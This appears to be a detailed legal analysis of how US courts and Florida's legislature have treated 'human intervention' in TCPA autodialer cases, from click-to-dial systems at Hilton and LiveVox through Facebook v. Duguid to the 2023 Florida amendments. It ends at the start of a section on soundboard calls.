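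The D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's treatment of both capacity and functions. Other courts then disagreed about how much of the older orders survived. Ikuta concluded that the FCC's earlier rulings on the definition no longer bound her court, because the 2015 proceeding had reopened them. Cabranes thought the 2003, 2008 and 2012 orders had survived, since they had consistently covered dialing from lists, and he treated them as persuasive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) reported that the Second Circuit read "capacity" to mean what a device can currently do, without changes to its hardware or software. Ikuta left the meaning of "capacity" open.

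### *Marks v. Crunch San Diego*

Ikuta was writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Jordan Marks had joined a Crunch gym in 2012 and received three text messages from it over eleven months. Courts treat a text as a call under the TCPA. A Crunch employee logged in to a web service called Textmunication, selected the recipients, wrote the message and chose a date and time. The service then sent the messages at that time. A trial court ruled for Crunch because the service had no random or sequential number generator.

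The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in September 2018. It found the definition ambiguous and looked to the rest of the statute, which allows autodialed calls to people who have consented. A firm could hardly make those calls without a list of people to call. Congress had also exempted calls to collect debts owed to the federal government, which need a list of debtors. The Eleventh Circuit later replied that the debt exemption could refer to recorded-voice calls, which the same provision restricts. The Supreme Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading of "store" in 2021, but that reading was separate from Ikuta's conclusion about human involvement.

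Crunch had argued that an autodialer must work without any human intervention. Ikuta disagreed, because the phrase "automatic telephone dialing system" requires only the dialing to be automatic. Congress knew that someone must at least "flip the switch", and if that counted as human intervention, no machine would be an autodialer. At a 1991 hearing, a witness had described a magazine's pitch for autodialers, in which the owner comes home from work and turns on the machine "just like turning on a radio".

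This case was fairly easy, however, because Crunch did not dispute that the service dialed automatically. The court did not have to decide how much more the employee would have had to do for the dialing not to count as automatic. Hudson Cook's *Ninth Circuit Adds Its Two Cents to Piggy Bank of TCPA Autodialer* points out that the court never explained what it meant by "automatically", "dial" or "triggered by a person". That left the status of click-to-dial systems unclear, since a worker who clicks before each call might be dialing or might only be triggering a machine that dials.

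### Which human act counts?

A person can enter the process at several points, and the answer depends on which of them the law treats as dialing.

The first step, uploading a list, does not count as human intervention under Ikuta's and Cabranes's reasoning. In both of their cases, people had put the numbers into the systems, and both judges still thought the systems could dial automatically. The telemarketers in the FCC's 2003 order had also loaded numbers into their predictive dialers. If uploading counted as human intervention, using a list would again take a machine outside the definition of an autodialer, which the FCC had been trying to prevent.

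It is harder to say whether pressing "play" or "send" on a whole campaign counts as human intervention. In 2016, Radames Duran texted a code to a Queens nightclub, La Boom Disco, to get free admission to a party. He then received at least 300 promotional texts by his count, or 121 by the club's. Damages of $500 per text would total between $60,500 and $150,000. The club argued that a person had uploaded the message, chosen when it would go out and started the sending.

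The trial judge ruled for the club because a person had chosen when to send the texts. She took this test from the 2003 order, in which the FCC called timing the "principal feature" of predictive dialing software. The test is easy to apply, but it lets a firm text thousands of people at once and stay outside the statute as long as a person picks the time.

Cabranes rejected it because the club's programs were not predictive dialers, and he saw no reason why a feature of those machines should define every autodialer. He concluded that dialing means entering a number to reach a particular phone. Someone who clicks "send" on a campaign tells the machine to dial, and is "one step removed" from dialing. Every dialing system needs some button or switch, so if one click counted as human intervention, hardly any system would be automatic.

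The hardest case is a system in which an agent presses a key for each call. Cabranes was not ruling on such a system, but he did discuss smartphones, to avoid classifying them all as autodialers. He wrote that a person who taps the name "John" is dialing, because the tap is a shortcut for John's number. A clicker agent's click resembles the tap because it also launches one call to one number. It would also pass the trial judge's test, since the call goes out when the agent clicks. But the phone's owner chose to call John, while software may have chosen the number on the agent's screen. In *Tabitha Evans v. Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency*, which also decided Glasser's appeal, Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2020) accepted the clicks at Hilton as human intervention.

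These results do not correspond to how much the person decides. Whoever compiles the list decides who will be called, which is probably the most important choice in the process, but that does not count as human intervention. A clicker agent may decide almost nothing and still keep the whole system outside the statute. Cabranes's two examples differ because one click on "send" starts hundreds or thousands of messages, while one tap on a name reaches one person. His reasoning does not settle how to treat a click that dials five numbers.

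## Workers hired to click: the human intervention test in court

If one press of a button could not make a whole campaign manual, a firm could have its workers press a button for every call. Two such systems are well documented because people who received the calls sued. Hilton used one to sell timeshares. The software company LiveVox supplied the other, mostly to debt collectors in the cases described here.

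### Hilton's two dialers

Hilton ran two copies of the same call center software. According to one of its own exhibits, it used the first, an ordinary automatic dialer, for landlines and for customers who had agreed to receive calls, and the second, called Intelligent Mobile Connect, for calls that the TCPA restricted. The National Consumer Law Center and two other consumer groups, which supported Glasser's appeal, cited a side-by-side diagram of the two systems and said they appeared identical except for the clicker agent.

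A call on the second system began with a list of people who had joined Hilton's loyalty program, booked a room or bought a timeshare. Hilton removed the landline numbers from the list once a week. Software took a customer's record from the list and put the name and number on the screen of a clicker agent in Orlando, Florida. According to Hilton Grand Vacations, the screen also showed how many closer agents were talking, how many were free and how many customers were on hold.

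When the clicker agent pressed "Make Call", the number went to a server in Florence, Kentucky, hundreds of miles away. The server dialed it and passed the call to a "closer" agent if software detected that a person had answered.

The two sides disagreed about what happened after the click. Hilton's lawyers said the server dialed immediately. Glasser's lawyers said the click only put the number in a queue, and that a computer dialed it later, when no human was on the line.

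### LiveVox's "one click, one call"

Human Call Initiator was one of four dialers on LiveVox's platform, and one of the others was fully automatic. Judge Gonzalo Curiel of the US District Court for the Southern District of California traced a call through Human Call Initiator in his ruling on Richard Meier's lawsuit.

A client such as Allied Interstate, the debt collector that called Meier, uploaded a file of phone numbers and customer records to a database, chose a dialer, adjusted other settings and pressed "play". A program called the Automatic Call Distributor displayed the numbers on a clicker agent's screen. Each click sent one number through a queue to a group of servers that LiveVox kept for its non-automatic dialers, and from there to the public telephone network. If the servers detected a live voice, the distributor routed the call to a closer agent who was logged in and free.

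In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program*, another lawsuit over the same product, Bumb (2018) wrote that the clicker agent performed the last step, transferring the answered call. That would have given the worker something to do after the click. According to the more detailed testimony in Meier's case, software transferred the call.

Clients using LiveVox's automatic dialer uploaded the same kind of file and pressed the same "play" button. The dialer then placed the calls without clicker agents, at a rate meant to keep the closer agents busy.

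### What a clicker agent could do

| | Hilton | LiveVox |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a call | Yes, one per click | Yes, one per click |
| Choose whom to call | No, software supplied each record | No, software supplied the numbers |
| Skip a number | Disputed | No, according to the plaintiff in *Collins* |
| Choose when to call | Disputed | Only while a closer agent was free |
| See whether a closer agent was free | Yes, from counts on the screen | Yes, at least indirectly, because the screen showed no numbers otherwise |
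| Speak to the person called | No | No |

Hilton's expert, Kenneth Sponsler, and the dialer's manufacturer may disagree less than they seem to about whether agents could skip numbers. The manufacturer said that an agent who didn't click the number on the screen could only stop working. If so, an agent could leave a number undialed, as Sponsler said, but would not get another one until they clicked, so they could not choose which customers to call.

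It is harder to say who controlled the timing of the calls. Rian Logan, a consultant for the company that sold the dialer, testified that clicker agents made "human-based" decisions because they controlled the pace of the calls. He also said that clicking "Make Call" would not make a call if no closer agent was free. The consumer groups took the second statement to mean that the computer was in charge. They also quoted the manufacturer's explanation of a setting called the "governor", which limited how many calls the clicker agents could launch for each available closer agent. The clicker agents could therefore set the pace only up to the software's limit.

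The governor also affects whether calls are abandoned. Hilton told the Supreme Court that its clicker agents could not launch calls when no closer agent was available. Calls could still be abandoned if the governor allowed several calls for each available closer agent, because an agent can talk to only one customer at a time. The manufacturer described the governor as the main way to control the abandonment rate, which would make little sense if the system never abandoned calls. Eric Beekman, a senior Hilton director, also testified that customers who had answered could be left waiting for a sales agent.

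### Three seconds a click

Allied Interstate made 10,000 or more calls a day with LiveVox's clicker system. One person making 10,000 clicks in an eight-hour shift would have to click every 2.9 seconds without a break. Allied may have divided the work among many people, so this figure doesn't estimate anyone's actual pace, but it illustrates how little time a clicker agent could spend on each number and still count as the human who intervened.

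Hilton's operation was larger. The consumer groups' figure of 15.9 million calls, which they said went to mobile phones, covers about six months. They also said that Hilton made over 2.6 calls every second, 24 hours a day, but that rate is too high for their total. Glasser's lawsuit covered the 169 days from October 16, 2013 to April 2, 2014, and 15.9 million calls spread evenly over that period would be about 1.1 a second. The higher rate would be about right if Hilton called for ten hours a day.

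That averages 94,000 calls a day. Ten people clicking every 2.9 seconds for eight hours could launch them all. At a more comfortable pace of one click every ten seconds, Hilton would have needed 33 people. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each click would cost 1.2 cents at the faster pace and 4.2 cents at the slower one. Saunders and Carter (2018), in *Comments of National Consumer Law Center*, found a robocall service advertising calls of up to 15 seconds for one cent. A clicker agent could therefore easily double the cost of launching a call. This supports Hilton's complaint about expense, but the added cost is still tiny next to damages of $500 a call.

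### "Illusory" intervention or compliance?

Glasser's lawyers argued first that no person dialed the number. Their expert, Randall Snyder, agreed that nothing would happen without a click, but said the worker was "not involved in the process of dialing telephone numbers" because the server did that. Hilton's lawyers had a good answer in Cabranes's smartphone example, since a phone also sends the digits itself after its owner taps a name. If the test were only what sent the digits, almost every modern phone call would count as automatic.

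The consumer groups objected that the clicker agents decided nothing. They called the human involvement "illusory" and compared the worker to an automaton that did only what the machine it replaced had done. Sponsler replied that agents watched the console to see whether closer agents were free, then decided whether to call. This is weak evidence of judgment, because the software already blocked calls when nobody was free to take them.

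Hilton's lawyers later made an argument to the Supreme Court that did not depend on the worker's judgment. They asked the justices to imagine that Hilton had hired the singer Billy Joel to dial numbers by hand as fast as he could, with salespeople taking over each call. They argued that even if he dialed too fast for the salespeople, causing awkward pauses and dropped calls, nobody would doubt that a human had placed every call.

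This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "automatic". But Joel would have to enter ten digits for every call, which would slow him down however talented he was. A clicker agent presses only one button, so the comparison leaves out the main practical difference between dialing by hand and clicking.

The consumer groups also argued that the click made no difference to the people called, who still got large numbers of unwanted calls and sometimes had to wait for someone to speak. Hilton denied that its system worked like a predictive dialer and said that delays had nothing to do with human intervention. But in 2003 the FCC had sided with consumer groups that made much the same argument about calls from lists.

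Finally, the two sides disagreed about whether Hilton had set up the second system to evade the law or to comply with it. The consumer groups wanted courts to interpret consumer protection laws in a way that discourages evasion. Hilton pointed out that it called only its own customers.

Hilton's claim to have complied is hard to refute, because the FCC had never said how much human intervention was enough, and a company could honestly claim compliance by supplying the minimum consistent with the FCC's words. The consumer groups were right that such minimal intervention defeated much of the rule's purpose, but the remedy was a clearer rule. Saunders and Carter had asked for one in June 2018, when they urged the FCC to "clearly and forcefully" shut down evasions such as clicker systems. In its January 2021 brief, Hilton cited the FCC's two requests for public comments on the subject in 2018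 as a reason for the Supreme Court to stay out of it.

### Glasser loses twice

Because an agent had to start the process, Judge James Whittemore of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not think it mattered that a computer dialed the number. He noted that Snyder, an expert whose client said there had been no human intervention, had testified, "I don't necessarily know what human intervention is." The FCC's orders did not define the term either.

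In January 2020 the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the ruling of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sutton, who wrote the opinion, decided mainly that an autodialer has to generate numbers randomly or sequentially, which Hilton's equipment did not do. As a second reason, he wrote that even if dialing from a list were enough, Hilton's technology "requires meaningful human interaction to dial telephone numbers: An employee's choice initiates every call" (quoted in Manatt's *Circuit Split Continues*).

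Sutton accepted that turning on a machine would not be enough, but he thought Hilton's workers did "everything except press the numbers on a phone". This is an exaggeration, because software chose the customer, detected whether a person had answered and found a salesperson to take the call.

It is also hard to see how he could rely on an employee's "choice". Both courts decided the case by summary judgment, which ends a lawsuit without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The consumer groups had argued for a trial because the parties disagreed about how much discretion the clicker agents had. The ruling makes sense only if that discretion was legally unimportant. Everyone agreed that no call went out without a click, and that was enough for the court. "Meaningful" in this opinion therefore seems to mean little more than "necessary".

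Judge Beverly Martin disagreed with Sutton about the number generator. She thought a machine could be an autodialer just because it stored numbers. But she agreed with him about the clicks, and wrote that Hilton's system involved "too much human intervention" to qualify. Glasser would therefore have lost even before a court that shared Martin's broader reading.

### The LiveVox rulings

Trial judges had been reaching the same result for years. Maurice Collins got 206 calls about overdue student loan payments in nine months of 2015, and they continued after he asked at least once for them to stop. At $500 per call, his claim would have been worth $103,000. His lawyers argued that human intervention had to be "meaningful", and that a clicker agent working through a list with no "decline", "next" or "skip" button did not meet that standard.

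Bumb did not say that Collins was wrong about the missing buttons. She acknowledged that the human's part "may seem minimal", but said that every court to examine the issue had found it sufficient. Since the system could not start a call without a click, it was not an autodialer. In *LiveVox HCI is still not an autodialer so stop asking*, the law firm Sessions counted at least nine rulings in favor of the product and none against.

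That record is impressive, but the rulings were not independent of one another. Bumb supported her conclusion with a list of earlier cases, and later judges quoted her sentence about them. The passages she quoted mostly repeat that the system required a click, and none considers whether a worker who cannot skip a number is exercising any judgment.

In *Michele Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service, Inc*, Wright (2019) did face the argument that the click was a sham. Ammons had received 77 calls in 73 days about an overdue phone bill. She answered five, for a total of less than four minutes, and twice told the debt collector to stop. Her lawyers said that LiveVox had "[t]ransparently designed" the system to "insert an unnecessary person into the process".

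According to the debt collector's own evidence, LiveVox had deliberately designed the system to need a person. Wright saw no problem with that, because the statute covers machines that can dial automatically and this one could not. Both sides were in a sense right about the clicker agent, because LiveVox could place calls without one, as its automatic dialer showed, but had built this system so that it would not work without one.

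Snyder had prepared a report for Ammons too, but Wright excluded it because her lawyers disclosed it about eight weeks late. Ammons also sued under federal and California debt collection laws. The federal law prohibits repeated calls made with intent to annoy, abuse or harass, even if a clicker agent launches them. Courts can infer that intent from the number and pattern of the calls.

In Meier's case, Curiel at least tried to explain why such a small act should count. A single click might seem minimal, he wrote, but "it is not in aggregate". Clicker agents had to keep clicking as long as calls went out, whereas the client pressed "play" only once. This explains how clicking differs from switching on a machine, but it does not show that the agents decided anything. Repeating a click adds no judgment if the worker has no basis for withholding it.

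Meier, who represented himself, also argued that the court should look at LiveVox's whole platform. All four dialers used the same database and call distributor. A client could switch from the clicker system to the automatic dialer by stopping a campaign, clicking "requeue", choosing the other dialer from a menu, clicking "requeue" again and pressing "play". The client did not have to upload the numbers again. Curiel agreed that the change required very little.

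He still ruled against Meier, because the statute's test is the capacity of the "equipment", and he counted only the parts that had placed the calls to Meier as equipment. The clicker system had its own queue and servers, and turning it into an autodialer would have required some reconstruction. Curiel also worried that a broader definition would cover any dialer that shared a database with an automatic one.

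Curiel counted Allied's decision to avoid the automatic dialer in its favor, writing that Congress did not intend to punish companies that "take pains" to comply with the law. The consumer groups had used the same kind of evidence to accuse Hilton of evasion. In January 2022, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the ruling of the US District Court for the Southern District of California in an unpublished decision that is not binding precedent. The appeals court relied first on the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling about number generators, but added that Curiel was also right about the clicker system.

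### Why pressing "send" was different

Businesses that sent mass text messages had less success with the human intervention defense. In *Blow v. Bijora, Inc.* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered a platform on which people wrote the messages, decided when to send them and pressed a button. These people decided more than a clicker agent did. But the court thought human involvement was "unnecessary at the precise point of action" that the TCPA restricted, when the technology sent the texts to hundreds or thousands of phones.

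The National Consumer Law Center considered this case very similar to Glasser's because in both a person pressed a button and a machine did the rest. Hilton Grand Vacations answered that one press on a texting platform could release a thousand messages, while clicking "Make Call" launched only one call. Cabranes made much the same distinction when he ruled against the nightclub La Boom Disco.

Pressing a button has sometimes counted as enough human intervention in a texting case. In *Gragg v. Orange Cab Co.* (2014), a federal court in Washington State ruled that a taxi company's system was not an autodialer. The system required an agent to press "accept", according to the law firm Severson.

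Whittemore cited other cases in which the human became involved too early or too late. In an Illinois case about text messages, people had only gathered the numbers for the database. In a Tennessee case, operators waited to take calls once somebody answered, and the court said as a matter of common sense that this was not human intervention in launching the calls. A Pennsylvania court ruled in 2014 that a system did not require human intervention because it loaded thousands of numbers into a dialer and brought in a person only after someone picked up. The defendant, Allied Interstate, later won against Meier with a system that used clicker agents.

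Together, the cases suggest that human intervention counted if each call or message needed its own human act at the moment of launch. The courts did not require the person to choose the recipient, know anything about them or have a reason to call.

Requiring one click per call also does not limit how many calls a firm makes for each free salesperson. In the earlier example with ten free agents, a predictive dialer that called 50 numbers at once abandoned about 11% of the people who answered. If clicker agents launched the same 50 calls at the same moment, just as many people would find nobody on the line, but under these rulings none of the calls would count as automatic.

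## The Supreme Court declines to measure automation

Paying clicker agents made sense only while courts accepted human intervention as a defense. In April 2021, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, the US Supreme Court declined to read the TCPA as making human intervention the test. The case did not involve call centers.

### Login alerts for a man with no account

Facebook offered to text its users whenever somebody opened their account from a new device. Noah Duguid received several of these alerts, although he had never had a Facebook account or given the company his number. He asked Facebook by text and email to stop, but the alerts kept coming, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021). CBS News reported that Facebook thought his number might once have belonged to a user who had signed up for the alerts.

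Duguid sued under the TCPA. The trial court dismissed the case because Facebook sent its alerts to particular numbers in a database rather than numbers it had generated. The Ninth Circuit revived the case, following its own ruling in *Marks* that a machine can be an autodialer if it stores numbers and dials them automatically.

The Supreme Court therefore had to settle the lower courts' dispute over "store" and "produce". The justices unanimously agreed with Facebook that an autodialer must use a number generator to store or produce phone numbers, as Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on the convention that a modifier at the end of a simple list normally applies to the whole list. She quoted it from a book by Duguid's lawyer, Bryan Garner, and former Justice Antonin Scalia.

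The convention matches how people usually read. A library that forbids members to "borrow or reserve books using another person's card" still lets them borrow books with their own. Duguid relied mainly on the familiar objection that a number generator does not store anything, but the Court thought the text was clear enough to outweigh it. The Court also suggested in footnote 7 that a generator might help with storage if a machine used it to choose the order in which to take numbers from an existing list, then stored those numbers to dial later. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected to treating such conventions as rules, which he thought would reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations".

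### Footnote 6

Like earlier judges, Sotomayor worried that Duguid's reading would cover ordinary mobile phones, whose owners could then owe damages for using speed dial or sending automatic replies. Duguid answered that a phone is not an autodialer because it needs human intervention. Firms had used the same argument for years to defeat lawsuits, and Duguid now needed it to limit his own reading.

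The Court rejected his answer in footnote 6, which Troutman quotes in *FACEBOOK IS OUT!*. It reasoned that all devices need some human intervention. For example, somebody has to program a phone to reply to texts in "do not disturb" mode, and somebody has to command a computer to produce random numbers and dial them. Congress restricted that kind of computer in 1991, so a human act cannot by itself take a machine outside the statute. A court would have to decide which human acts count, or how many, and the definition does not mention people, so it gives no guidance. The Court declined to attempt "such a difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much".

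This is a good reason not to add a human intervention test to the TCPA. But the lower courts' version, which required one human act per call, was fairly easy to apply because it ignored what the worker decided. If courts had considered the worker's discretion, as the consumer groups in Glasser's case wanted, they would have faced the difficulty the Court described. A judge would have had to say how long a clicker agent must look at a number before calling it, or how often an agent must decide not to call.

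### Dialing without the clicker

Since *Duguid*, a dialer that works from a stored list has generally fallen outside the federal definition, with or without a clicker agent. Troutman, a lawyer who defends callers, wrote on the day of the ruling that firms could now probably use most predictive dialers to call mobile phones without consent, even for marketing. If he was right, a company like Hilton could have made all its calls with its ordinary dialer and stopped paying people to click. The Court had narrowed the rule that clicker agents were meant to avoid, so companies had little federal reason left to use them.

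Firms still had some reason to be careful, because the definition covers equipment with the "capacity" to use a generator and the Court did not explain that word. According to the Congressional Research Service, three federal appeals courts had read it as what a device can do at the time of the call, while three others had focused on what an autodialer does. A firm might still face a lawsuit if its list dialer could also generate numbers. Troutman warned callers of this risk, and also that phone companies could block their calls and that states would write tougher laws if the industry went "nuts".

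### "Duguid's quarrel is with Congress"

The ruling dismayed consumer advocates. The National Consumer Law Center (2021) said in a press release that the definition now covered "few or none of the autodialers in use today". Its fact sheet, *What Has the U.S. Supreme Court Done?* (2021), listed callers, including debt collectors, banks, pharmacies, pollsters and political campaigns, that could probably now autodial mobile phones without consent if they used live agents. The people receiving these calls also lost the right to stop them by withdrawing consent, because the calls no longer required it.

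The privacy group EPIC had asked the Court to rule that the law covers machines that dial from lists or databases, as it recalled in *Supreme Court Weakens Autodialer Protections* (2021). Senator Markey and Representative Eshoo said in a statement published by Markey's office, *Senator Markey and Rep. Eshoo Blast Supreme Court Decision on Robocalls*, that Congress in 1991 had also been concerned about companies buying lists of numbers to call. They planned legislation to reverse the ruling.

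Duguid had predicted a "torrent of robocalls". The Court replied that the TCPA separately restricts artificial and recorded voices, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Autodialer Definition in 9-0 Defense Victory*, a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. McGuireWoods adds that the ruling did not affect the ban on telemarketing to numbers on the do-not-call list. Sotomayor wrote that "Duguid's quarrel is with Congress", which could change the definition of an autodialer if it was too narrow.

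The remaining prohibitions would have done little for several of the people who had sued over click-to-dial calls. The do-not-call rules cover sales calls, but Meier and Ammons complained about calls from debt collectors' live agents. Ammons could turn to the debt collection laws, but those require more than proof that a call was automatic and unwanted. The National Consumer Law Center pointed out that the do-not-call rules protect only residential lines, which excludes mobile phones used by small businesses.

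Congress could amend the statute, as the Court said, but it has not changed the definition. When a federal judge quoted it in January 2026, its wording was the same as in 1991. The Congressional Research Service had advised lawmakers that a definition tied to one technology might need amending again whenever callers found a new one.

National call counts cannot show whether the advocates' prediction came true. The National Consumer Law Center's 2021 fact sheet predicted that callers could now legally make hundreds of millions of previously unlawful calls and texts. Americans received nearly 60 billion robocalls in 2019, according to National Consumer Law Center (2020), and 46 billion in 2020, according to the fact sheet. The total had thus fallen by about 14 billion, or almost a quarter, before the Court ruled. Even 500 million calls and texts would be only about 1% of the 2020 total, and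 hard to distinguish from ordinary variation of that size.

Robocall totals also include calls that the ruling did not affect. Recorded calls still needed consent, and the rogue callers whom the Center described as ignoring the TCPA had no reason to wait for the ruling. Complaint figures are also limited because people usually cannot tell what kind of dialer called them.

### The click as a second defense

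Some plaintiffs based their claims on footnote 7. In *Brickman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022), consumers had given Facebook their numbers directly, but the plaintiff argued that Facebook used a number generator to decide the order in which it stored and texted those numbers. The Ninth Circuit rejected this theory, under which a machine that shuffled a customer list would have counted as an autodialer. According to Manatt's *Post-Facebook v. Duguid Litigation Roundup*, another court reached a similar result in 2023, in a case where a plaintiff named Perrong alleged that a system called numbers from a list randomly or sequentially.

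Defendants kept using the human intervention test. In its review of the early cases, insideARM, a news site for the debt collection industry, wrote that click-to-dial systems were probably no longer relevant, but that the case law did not yet reflect this. A federal court in California then ruled for Concentra in a lawsuit over text messages, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Human Intervention Still Answers the Call* (2021) reported that human intervention still helped defendants. Concentra's texting service had contacted people in the order their numbers were uploaded, so the company could also win under *Duguid* alone.

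Brian Kuch sued the mortgage company PHH over calls to his mobile phone made with LiveVox's click-to-dial system. In August 2021, a few months after *Duguid*, Leslie Foschio, a magistrate judge in western New York, concluded that the system might be an autodialer after all. *Click to Dial on the Ropes?*, an article on the defense-side blog TCPAWorld, expresses bafflement at the ruling. It points out that neither party had discussed whether the system's capacity to generate numbers mattered, although *Duguid* had just made that the main question.

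PHH's main problem was that it relied on a declaration by a LiveVox executive, Laurence Siegel, whom it had not properly disclosed as a witness. LiveVox's general counsel, Mark Mallah, insisted in TCPAWorld's *HITTING BACK* (2021) that Foschio had accepted the declaration as showing that the system was manual, and had refused to rely on it only because of PHH's mistake. Mallah was defending his company's product, but the ruling does seem to concern disclosure deadlines more than clicking.

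PHH won anyway because Kuch had consented to its calls. He had told the company not to call him with an autodialer, which may be why it used the click-to-dial system, but Foschio thought the statute did not let people limit their consent to particular kinds of dialing. The US District Court for the Western District of New York adopted his recommendation on consent in December, in *Kuch v. PHH Mortgage Corporation* (2021), and treated the autodialer dispute as moot. In 2023 the same court found a plaintiff's autodialer claims against a medical debt collector no longer viable, according to the law firm Orrick's *District Court allows prerecorded-voice-based claims to proceed* (2023).

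The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Siegel's word more weight in *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates*, decided on January 16, 2026. Gail Wofford had received hundreds of calls from a debt collector that used another LiveVox product, PRA Manual Click. Siegel had declared in 2021 that this product could not generate random or sequential numbers, did not store numbers or dial predictively, and needed a person to launch every call. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the debt collector. She listed the manual launch among several features and did not say whether it alone would have been enough.

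Wofford, who had no lawyer, challenged Siegel with web pages showing that LiveVox and the company that bought it offered platforms that could work as autodialers. Lin replied that only the platforms used to call Wofford mattered, citing the Ninth Circuit's decision against Meier as persuasive. Wofford had compared LiveVox's technology to a fast car, and Lin answered that a car with a device limiting it to 60 miles an hour cannot go faster. Wofford also suspected that the product had changed since 2021, but she had no evidence.

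TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026) welcomed the decision but warned that Wofford's arguments were "underdeveloped" and that no expert had examined the system for her. The case is therefore weak authority on click-to-dial, but it shows how much such a lawsuit depends on the seller's own description of its software. Foschio would not rely on Siegel's declaration and thought LiveVox's system might be an autodialer. Wofford lost her case after Lin accepted another declaration from Siegel.

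### Judges and the FCC

The human intervention test began as a phrase in an FCC order, and consumer groups asked the FCC to stop firms from exploiting it. The FCC is now less able to do that because of *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unwanted faxes. The Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA and must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A judge could therefore disagree if the FCC announced that a clicker agent's click does not count as human intervention.

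*McLaughlin* may also weaken the protections that *Duguid* left in place. The Court in *Duguid* assumed without deciding that a text message is a call, and the FCC has repeatedly said that it is. But on July 14, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that "telephone call" does not include texts in the TCPA provision that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. The National Consumer Law Center's *Best Practices Today's Fast Changing TCPA Environment* reports that the court relied on *McLaughlin*. The Center's 2021 fact sheet had listed telemarketing texts to residential mobile phones among the messages that remained illegal without consent. In the Seventh Circuit, recipients of these texts can no longer sue under that provision.

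### Florida's "or" and "and"

States can write their own definitions, and Florida's had never mentioned a number generator. Even before *Duguid*, its law covered an "automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers", according to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2021). But it allowed automatically dialed calls with live messages if, for example, the caller had screened out people on the state's do-not-call list.

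Florida's legislature made the law much stricter from July 1, 2021, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, through a bill the House passed 115 to 0. The revised section of the Florida Statutes, *Telephone solicitation* (2021), required companies to get written consent before using such a system for a sales call. The person called could sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award for a willful or knowing violation. The law firm Goodwin explained in *The Florida Do Not Call Act* (2021) that a system now qualified if it selected or dialed numbers.

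Two years later the Florida Legislature changed "or" to "and". *Chapter 2023-150* (2023), which the governor approved on May 25, 2023, requires written consent only if an automated system both selects and dials the numbers, or if the call plays a recording. The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 761* (2023) records votes of 99 to 14 in the House and 29 to 10 in the Senate. The legislature had also considered a Senate bill that, as filed, defined an autodialer by its number generator, much as federal law does, but the enacted text omits that definition.

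The table compares the three definitions, on the assumption that software "selects" a number when it picks the next one from a list and that a worker "dials" by clicking.

| System | Federal law since *Duguid* | Florida, 2021: "or" | Florida, 2023: "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software generates numbers and dials them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Predictive dialer works through a list | Generally outside | Covered | Covered |
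| Software picks the number, worker clicks | Generally outside | Covered | Outside |
| Worker picks the number, software dials | Generally outside | Covered | Outside |
| Worker picks the number and enters every digit | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Under the 2021 wording of the Florida law, using a clicker agent did not exempt a system, because software still chose whom to call next. Hilton, whose clicker agents worked in Orlando, would have needed written consent for the same sales calls that the federal courts had allowed. To avoid the rule, a firm would have had to have people both choose whom to call and place the calls. TCPAWorld noted in 2021 that the Florida law and the *Duguid* footnotes had drawn attention to "human selection" systems, in which a worker also chooses the order of the calls.

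The 2023 wording lets a firm automate either selection or dialing, but not both, without coming under the law. This revives the old argument over whether an agent's click counts as dialing. If it does, the system is outside the law. If the click only tells a server to dial, as Glasser's expert maintained, the system both selects and dials, and the law still applies. The statute defines neither term. "Selection" is just as uncertain, because a person usually compiles the list. If compiling it counts as selecting the numbers, even a predictive dialer with no clicker agents may be outside the law.

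The 2023 act also limited the consent rule to unsolicited calls, which exclude calls to anyone with a prior or existing business relationship with the caller. Many of Hilton's calls would probably have fallen under that exclusion even without a click. According to a note in the 2023 Florida Statutes, the changes applied even to proposed class actions already in court, unless a judge had certified the class by the time the act took effect.

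The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Florida Significantly Narrows FTSA*, says Florida had "led the way" in extending telemarketing law to a wide range of automated calling technologies. For a firm calling strangers in Florida, a clicker agent may now matter more under state law than under federal law. The federal definition generally already excludes a predictive dialer with a stored list, but because of the "and" in Florida's definition, the firm may need the agent's click to avoid the written consent requirement.

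## Operators who speak in recordings: soundboard calls and AI voices

Unlike a clicker agent, a soundboard operator takes part in the conversation by listening to the person who answered and replying with recorded clips. The operator presses a key to play the clip that best fits what the person just said, and can speak aloud if no clip fits. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) that the person called sometimes, but not always, learns that a human is playing the clips.

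### Written consent for recorded messages

The FTC's 2003 limits on abandoned calls had already ruled out sales campaigns that used only recordings, because a person who hears only a recording never reaches a live representative. In 2008 the FTC restricted recordings directly by amending the Telemarketing Sales Rule to forbid "any outbound telephone call that delivers a prerecorded message" unless the consumer had agreed in writing to such calls from that seller. Telemarketers had until September 1, 2009 to comply with the consent requirement. Charities could still play recordings to their members and previous donors without written consent.

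Mehta thought these restrictions made selling by robocall "prohibitively expensive", so companies that used soundboards had good reason to want their calls left out.

The FTC's explanation of the 2008 rule gave them some hope. The FTC said that a sales call intrudes far more "when there is no human being on the other end of the line", and a soundboard call has one. But in the same passage it said that consumers would find even interactive recorded messages coercive. It did not say whether this was still true if a person chose the responses.

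### The 2009 letter

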